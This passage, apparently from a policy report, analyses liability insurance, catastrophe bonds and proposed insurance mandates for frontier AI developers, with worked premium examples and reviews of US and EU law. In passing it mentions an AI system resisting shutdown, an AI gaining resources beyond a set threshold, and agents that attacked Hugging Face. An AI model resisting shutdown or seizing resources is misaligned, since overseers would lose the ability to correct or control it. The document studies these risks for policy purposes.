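| The expected loss plus a 4% return on $300 million of capital | 2% | 6% |

Allowing for smaller claims would lower all of these figures. The quotes are also for a hypothetical policy, and an insurer that would rather not sell a policy may quote a high price.

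Experts' estimates could differ by much more than those in the table. Suppose the experts an insurer consults put the yearly chance of a full payout between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The fair premium would then be between $3 million and $30,000. The cheapest quote, $18 million, is six times the higher figure and 600 times the lower.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of averaging method can change the fair premium fivefold. If half say 1 in 100 and half say 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives a fair premium of $1.5 million, almost all of it due to the higher estimate. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, ten times lower than one estimate and ten times higher than the other, and gives a premium of $300,000. Experience would help only slowly. An insurer that began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should still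 give the higher one a 47.5% chance of being right after ten years without a payout.

The market price would move much less than the fair premium. An insurer that had to set aside the whole $300 million and had to earn 4% on it would charge $15 million if the chance were 1 in 100, and about $12 million if it were 1 in 10,000. A developer that made itself a hundred times safer would save only a fifth of its premium. Insurers that can spread their capital over many unrelated risks need to hold less for each, so their prices would depend more on the chance of a catastrophe, though the fair premium would still be a modest part of the market price.

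A $30 million premium is also tiny next to the funds of the companies that would pay it. It equals about 0.02% of the $131 billion Mowshowitz calculated Anthropic has on hand. The cover would have to be much larger for the activity effect Trout describes to slow anyone down. A $50 billion limit at 6% would cost $3 billion a year, but that limit is a hundred times the one at which Trout expects supply to fail.

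### Losses that no premium includes

Losses above the policy limit don't affect the price. In the invented example, the epidemic accounts for 82% of the damage the developer would owe on average, but only 3% of the insurer's expected payout. If the developer halved the chance of an epidemic, the fair premium would fall by $37,500 a year. Halving the chance of the criminal attacks would lower it by $900,000, although it would prevent far less harm.

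The judgment-proof problem has the same effect on the developer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The company would be ruined either way, so it would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or two million.

Liability insurance also leaves out harm that nobody can trace to whoever caused it. Trout accepts that insuring diffuse harms, such as the gradual closure of newsrooms under pressure from social media and online advertising, will always be difficult. A criminal's use of AI may also leave no trace. If victims could prove a developer's responsibility in only one case out of five, the premium would reflect at most a fifth of the harm.

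Insurance premiums don't reflect the most extreme outcomes. *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (Levine, 2025) points out that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. An insurer has no reason to charge for a claim that nobody could make, or for one so large that the insurer would fail whatever premium it had collected. So two developers could pay the same premium even if one was much more likely to cause human extinction.

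Insurance against smaller disasters could still reduce larger ones if both have the same causes, as small and large fuel leaks usually did. Better protection against the theft of AI models might similarly prevent both ordinary cybercrime and a terrorist attack. But an insurer would save very little on ordinary claims from a safeguard that matters only in the worst case, such as a way to regain control of a system that resists shutdown.

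### Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices

Investors might price risks that insurers avoid. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate company to hold the money raised from the bonds, and would pay investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the developer's liabilities. Because the money would be set aside in advance, victims' compensation from it wouldn't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

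The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would want a coupon of 10% to 14%. It gets this range by multiplying the expected loss by four to six, then adding the expected loss. In the trade data it cites, the multiple normally already includes the expected loss, so the same assumptions would give 8% to 12%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds at the coupon rates in the article. Anthropic's copyright settlement was at least three times that amount. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required developers to take part, but that would still be at most a tenth of the $50 billion grid failure in the invented example.

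The bonds could provide useful information even if they covered little of the damage. Investors could trade them every day, so their prices might move when a developer released a new model or reported an accident. Insurance premiums change once a year, and outsiders seldom see them.

But the 2% expected loss is an assumption, and a sale wouldn't show whether it was correct. A coupon of 12% could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want six times that, or expect to lose 4% and want three times that. Investors may also demand a higher return because an AI disaster, unlike a hurricane, would probably make the shares of AI companies fall at the same time as the bonds. The article suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but the cost of doing so would raise the coupon even if the chance of a disaster stayed the same.

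The article also claims that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would signal a higher risk of AI catastrophe than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors also avoid things they don't understand. They have bought very few terrorism bonds, and it would be odd to conclude from this that terrorism is more common than governments think. Investors can eventually accept a new risk, as they did with cyber catastrophe bonds. The first dedicated one appeared in 2023, according to NAIC, about two decades after the cyber insurance market began.

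The price also depends on the event that triggers a payout:

| Trigger | Advantage | What the price would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Matches the developer's actual liability | The chance that victims sue and win, possibly years later |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set threshold | Pays quickly | The chance of that event, whether or not it does much harm |
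| Total AI losses across the industry | Avoids arguments over which developer was at fault | The danger from all developers together |

An industry-wide trigger would give each developer little reason to be careful, because its own conduct would barely affect the coupon. The article proposes to correct this with a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. The index would then distinguish safer developers from riskier ones, which people hope the market will do. Somebody would have to decide how much each safety practice is worth, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone yet knows.

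Investors could give more useful information about the differences between developers. Suppose that two developers sold bonds with the same size, term and trigger, and investors demanded a 10% coupon from one and 14% from the other. Both coupons would include a similar reward for uncertainty and for the link with the stock market, so most of the gap would reflect investors' belief that the second developer was more dangerous. People could act on that gap without knowing the true probability of a disaster. The second developer would pay $4 million a year more than its rival for every $100 million of cover, and its managers would have to explain the difference.

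## Proposals to require AI developers to insure

Frontier AI developers do not appear to have a legal duty to insure against catastrophes in the United States, the European Union or Britain. They have little reason to buy cover beyond the value of their own assets, because the extra payout would go to other people. Several scholars want governments to require insurance, but their proposals differ in who must take part, how much cover they need and who pays when it runs out.

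### The law in late 2026

American laws on frontier AI mostly make developers assess and report their own risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign laws and found four recurring measures, none of them insurance: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the danger. California's SB 53 of 2025 limits fines to $1 million per violation and barely addresses who pays for harm, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out. Illinois and New York also require outside audits, according to CSIS.

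Congress has concentrated on oversight and liability:

- The FRONTIER Act would have licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).
- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
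- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

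None of these seems to require developers to buy insurance. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for harm caused by AI agents or how careful their developers must be.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, with compensation for death or injury limited to €2 million. The European Commission left the requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence, but does not require them to carry insurance.

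### Why insurance needs liability behind it

A liability insurer pays only what the law makes the policyholder owe. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which suggested that insurance might lead companies to consider the harm they cause. If gaps in the law, legal immunity or weak enforcement mean developers don't have to pay for that harm, premiums stop reflecting the risk, even where a state requires developers to insure.

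An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, and so lower the fair premium for insuring it. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444 covers "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. If a developer had to carry $2 billion of cover and faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that used up the policy, the fair premium would be $2 million a year. If the law defeated nine claims in ten, the fair premium would fall to $200,000, although the disaster would be just as likely.

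Ohio's House Bill 628 offers narrower protection: courts would presume that a developer was not liable for a harm if a licensed verifier had approved its precautions against that kind of harm. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or deceit. Weil and Arnold warn that protecting developers in return for light measures such as transparency would remove their incentive to take any precaution the rules don't name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that complying with federal rules should not itself create immunity.

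A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead make a frontier developer pay for any catastrophic harm its AI model causes, without the victim having to prove a defect. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

### The main designs

In 2024 Trout proposed a system modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by cost, type of technical failure, type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was damaged. Within the supply chain, only the developer would be liable, and claimants would not have to prove negligence.

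Trout would also limit the developer's liability and require it to insure. The limit would keep premiums affordable. He argues that a limit need not make developers careless, because their assets already limit what they can pay. A limit well above those assets, combined with insurance, would make them pay more than they would now. He doubts that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would instead make them reduce their activity.

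In 2025 Trout compared two ways to require AI developers to insure. The one he rejects would require many developers, and the businesses that use their models, to insure against a wide range of harms, with policy limits of about $100 million. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes. Trout expects that insurers would compete to sell this cover, set prices with little research and adjust them as claims came in. The largest developers would insure through captives, which are insurers they own.

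The requirement Trout prefers would apply only to the few companies at the frontier of AI development, and only to named catastrophes. Each company would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating. The insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or failures that spread through widely used AI agents. Cover from a "pure" captive insurer, which insures only its parent company, would not count.

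Ordinary insurers would probably not sell that much cover, so Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, governments would make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns its surplus to members, and it could borrow engineers from them.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest disasters. The nuclear industry's pool instead pays for accidents too large for a plant's own policy. The proposed AI pool would help mainly with losses that private insurers already handle best.

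*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, under a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from American state funds that make insurers pay the customers of a failed rival. The proposal would not require insurance, but developers might form a mutual insurer to protect themselves.

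CSIS wants better information before any large guarantee. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports for ordinary failures and compulsory reports for severe ones. State insurance commissioners would identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure, and require insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI. Governments would license private verifiers to check AI systems. Congress would also prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that exceed what private insurance and an industry pool can pay. CSIS's example of this layered arrangement comes from the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues.

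| Design | Who takes part | Harms | Private money | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style system (Trout, 2024) | Frontier developers, by law | Critical AI Occurrences | Compulsory cover for a limited liability | Government, for uninsurable risks |
| Broad requirement, which Trout rejects | Many developers and users of AI, by law | Many, but insurers may exclude catastrophes | About $100 million, from any insurer or captive | The company, then its victims |
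| Narrow requirement, which Trout prefers | A few frontier developers, by law | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions | $2 billion or more, from a mutual or insurers' pool | Possibly a government backstop |
| Three tiers (*Reinsuring AI*) | Frontier developers, by law | Recurring and catastrophic | Compulsory insurance and an industry pool | Federal reinsurance |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | All frontier developers, by law | Catastrophes | The responsible developer's own funds | The other developers |
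| Staged backstop (CSIS) | No duty to buy | Catastrophic losses that strike many policyholders | About $500 million, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions | Federal government |

### What $2 billion of cover would change

The illustrative firm in the first section has $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Spending $100 million to halve that chance would reduce its expected losses by only $25 million a year. With a compulsory $2 billion policy at a fair price, halving the risk would also cut its premium from $2 million to $1 million. The total saving would still be only $26 million, so the firm wouldn't pay for the precaution.

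An insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover. If the law forbids the firm to operate without a policy, the firm will comply as long as its business earns more than the precaution costs. But the insurer has little reason to insist, because the precaution would save it only $1 million a year in expected claims, and it would lose money if it spent more than that on inspections. A mutual owned by the developers might try harder, because a disaster at one developer would also hurt the others' business.

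Insurance could also make managers reconsider a risk they had dismissed. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger, because they will spend the least on avoiding it. If the firm's managers believe the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, they would value the precaution at $2.5 million a year. If an insurer's analysis convinced them that the chance was 1 in 1,000, they would value it at $25 million. That increase is more than 20 times the effect of the premium, though the precaution would still look too expensive. Managers might also dismiss a high quote as the insurer charging extra for uncertainty.

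### Who could escape

Trout would bar pure captives because Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft already own captives and could use them to meet a requirement without any outside check. The money in a captive would still help victims, but its managers answer to the company they insure and are unlikely to tell it that its next model is too dangerous to release.

The law would also need to define a frontier developer. A draft bill that CSIS describes sets the threshold for large developers at $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with billions from investors but few sales could train a dangerous model and stay below it. Friedman notes that a threshold based on model size could miss dangerous models, because new methods may produce dangerous abilities in smaller ones. The duty to insure would also have to cover models still in testing, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

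An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce against foreign companies. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require foreign AI providers to register. But a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model can affect Americans without doing business in the United States.

Friedman's scheme involves no insurance policy that a developer could refuse or let lapse. A company could still avoid much of the bill by keeping its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law also applied to the parent company.

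A regulator should find it easy to check that the companies covered by an insurance requirement are complying. A flood insurance requirement covers millions of mortgages, whereas a regulator could examine the policies of a dozen AI developers every month.

### Pressure to keep prices low

AI developers are too few to sway elections as flood policyholders can, but they have money for lobbying, and governments want them to succeed. CSIS argues that government policy on insurance is a form of industrial policy and should speed up the use of AI, as China's government intends its own measures to do. A government with that aim will be tempted to keep premiums low, and developers learn little about their risk from premiums that are kept low.

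Trout suggests requiring insurers to hold a financial strength rating of at least A from AM Best, because an insurer that charged too little would struggle to keep that rating. The California Earthquake Authority, now rated B++, would not qualify. The rule might fail when it was most needed, because a legislature that found premiums too high could lower the required rating.

The pressure on premiums also depends on the kind of insurer. Members of a mutual like low premiums, but they also pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to set premiums that match the risk unless they expect a government rescue. A joint underwriting association needs regulators' approval to exist, so politicians would have an easy way to influence its prices. Under Friedman's scheme, developers would lobby over the formula instead. A developer with large sales would want it to depend on computing power,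 and one that trains enormous models but sells little would want it to depend on revenue.

### Charging for the government's promise

Trout and colleagues call the federal terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear system, which has earned the government a modest surplus. They suggest that the government could charge AI developers premiums in return for a backstop, or require security measures and transparency. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

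If the government promised to pay the $450 billion of harm that the illustrative firm could not, and the yearly chance of that harm were 1 in 1,000, the promise would cost an average of $450 million a year. CSIS says a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay, but this average includes the chance that it would.

How the government charged for this promise could matter far more than the private policy. Suppose it charged the firm $450 million a year and halved the charge if the firm halved its risk. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk would then save the firm $225 million in fees and $25 million in its own expected losses. These savings equal the full $250 million that society gains from the precaution, so the firm would have good reason to take it. If the guarantee were free, the firm would gain only the $25 million. A flat fee would not reward the precaution either,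 though it might keep out companies whose work is worth less than the danger it creates.

Charging this way would require the government to estimate the chance of a disaster and notice when a precaution reduced it. Trout suggests prediction markets might help set the price, but says they need considerable work. Weil and Arnold think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They would rather hold developers liable after harm occurs, but developers may then be unable to pay.

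Weil's partial answer, summarised by Trout and colleagues, is for courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked. Suppose near misses were 50 times as common as disasters, so that the illustrative firm had a 5% chance of a near miss each year. If each led to a $10 billion award, the firm would pay an average of $500 million a year, equal to the harm it was expected to cause. It could afford a $10 billion award but not a $500 billion one. However, a court would have to decide how close the disaster had been. Trout and colleagues also note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, so the measure best suited to uninsurable harm could make cover for other harm scarcer.

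### When cover would dull care

A $2 billion policy would hardly make the illustrative firm more careless about a $500 billion disaster, since the firm would lose everything with or without it. The effect on smaller disasters could be much larger. Suppose the firm also has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $2 billion incident, and could halve that chance for $5 million a year. Without insurance, the firm would take the precaution because it would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year. If the firm had a $2 billion policy and the insurer could not see whether it took the precaution, it would save nothing by doing so and would have no financial reason to spend the $5 million.

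Limiting the requirement to catastrophes would not prevent this if the threshold for a catastrophe were low. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a $2 billion incident would count.

The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes other ways that insurance could make developers less careful. A developer might release riskier models faster, delay a recall, or advertise its policy as proof of safety. The memo recommends that developers pay the first part of any loss from each new model release, and then perhaps 10% to 20% of the rest. They would not owe the percentage share on emergency costs in the first two or three days, so that they don't hesitate to contain the damage.

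The size of the deductible would matter most. If the firm had to pay only 20% of the cost of the $2 billion incident, halving the risk would save it $2 million a year, less than the precaution costs. If it had to pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the rest, halving the risk would save it $6 million a year, and it would take the precaution.

Friedman accepts that a developer might take less care if its rivals will pay for its disasters. His main remedy is to have the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. But he worries that bankrupting a leading developer could interrupt its safety research or put its technology in worse hands, so he also considers having the rivals start paying before that point.

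Friedman's scheme has a large advantage over a $2 billion policy because it gives each developer a financial stake in the others' safety. Suppose five developers each have $50 billion, and a $500 billion disaster at any of them would bankrupt them all. Halving one developer's risk is then worth $25 million a year to each of the five, or $125 million in total. That is more than the precaution costs, so they could all gain by sharing the cost. They would have to agree on who pays, though, and let competitors inspect their secret work. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to make such agreements legally safer. A disaster at one careless developer could also bankrupt the other four, even if they had been careful.

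### Objections to compulsory cover

If the law demands cover that nobody sells, AI development stops. Trout calls this "a pyrrhic victory", which is why he proposes a mutual and an insurers' pool. For $2 billion of cover, five developers could fund a mutual able to pay one full claim by contributing $400 million each, about 0.3% of the money that Anthropic has on hand. For the $150 billion of cover that would make the $100 million precaution worthwhile for the illustrative firm, they would need to contribute $30 billion each. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build might welcome a halt, but insurers' refusal to sell cover would be weak evidence that it is too dangerous.

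Requiring insurance could also protect the largest companies from competition. At 6% of the limit, the lowest rate in Trout's conversations with insurers, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million a year, nearly a quarter of the funds of a startup with $500 million. Trout suggests letting the required limit rise with a developer's activity. He also thinks the ban on captives would help smaller developers, because if the largest companies insured themselves, there might be no shared insurer for the rest. However, a mutual owned by established companies would set the price and conditions of cover for newcomers competing with its owners, so someone independent would have to review its decisions.

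Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability, since that would reduce the claims they pay. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence of insurers' influence. The Illinois bill suggests that developers will seek limits on their liability whether or not insurers join them.

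Trout argues that a single insurer could also hold back safety standards under a negligence rule, because courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding, and might avoid safety research that would raise the standard. This is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability, under which better precautions reduce what the insurer pays and low industry standards are no defence.

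Private rules might also displace public ones. A government that believes insurers are managing the danger may never hire the experts it needs to manage it itself. Trout accepts this concern but argues that private rules can lead to public ones. Fire insurers in the United States founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments have since turned many of its model codes into law, according to CSIS. Private checks may also work better when the government threatens to impose its own, as in nuclear power.

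The proposals for licensed verifiers raise the same concern. CSIS reports Weil's objection that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will look for lenient ones, as sellers of risky securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS, whose report received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, replies that the government would license the verifiers and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at risk. But under a law like Ohio's bill, a verifier's approval would protect the developer from most lawsuits, so the insurer would have little money at risk and little reason to question a lenient verifier.
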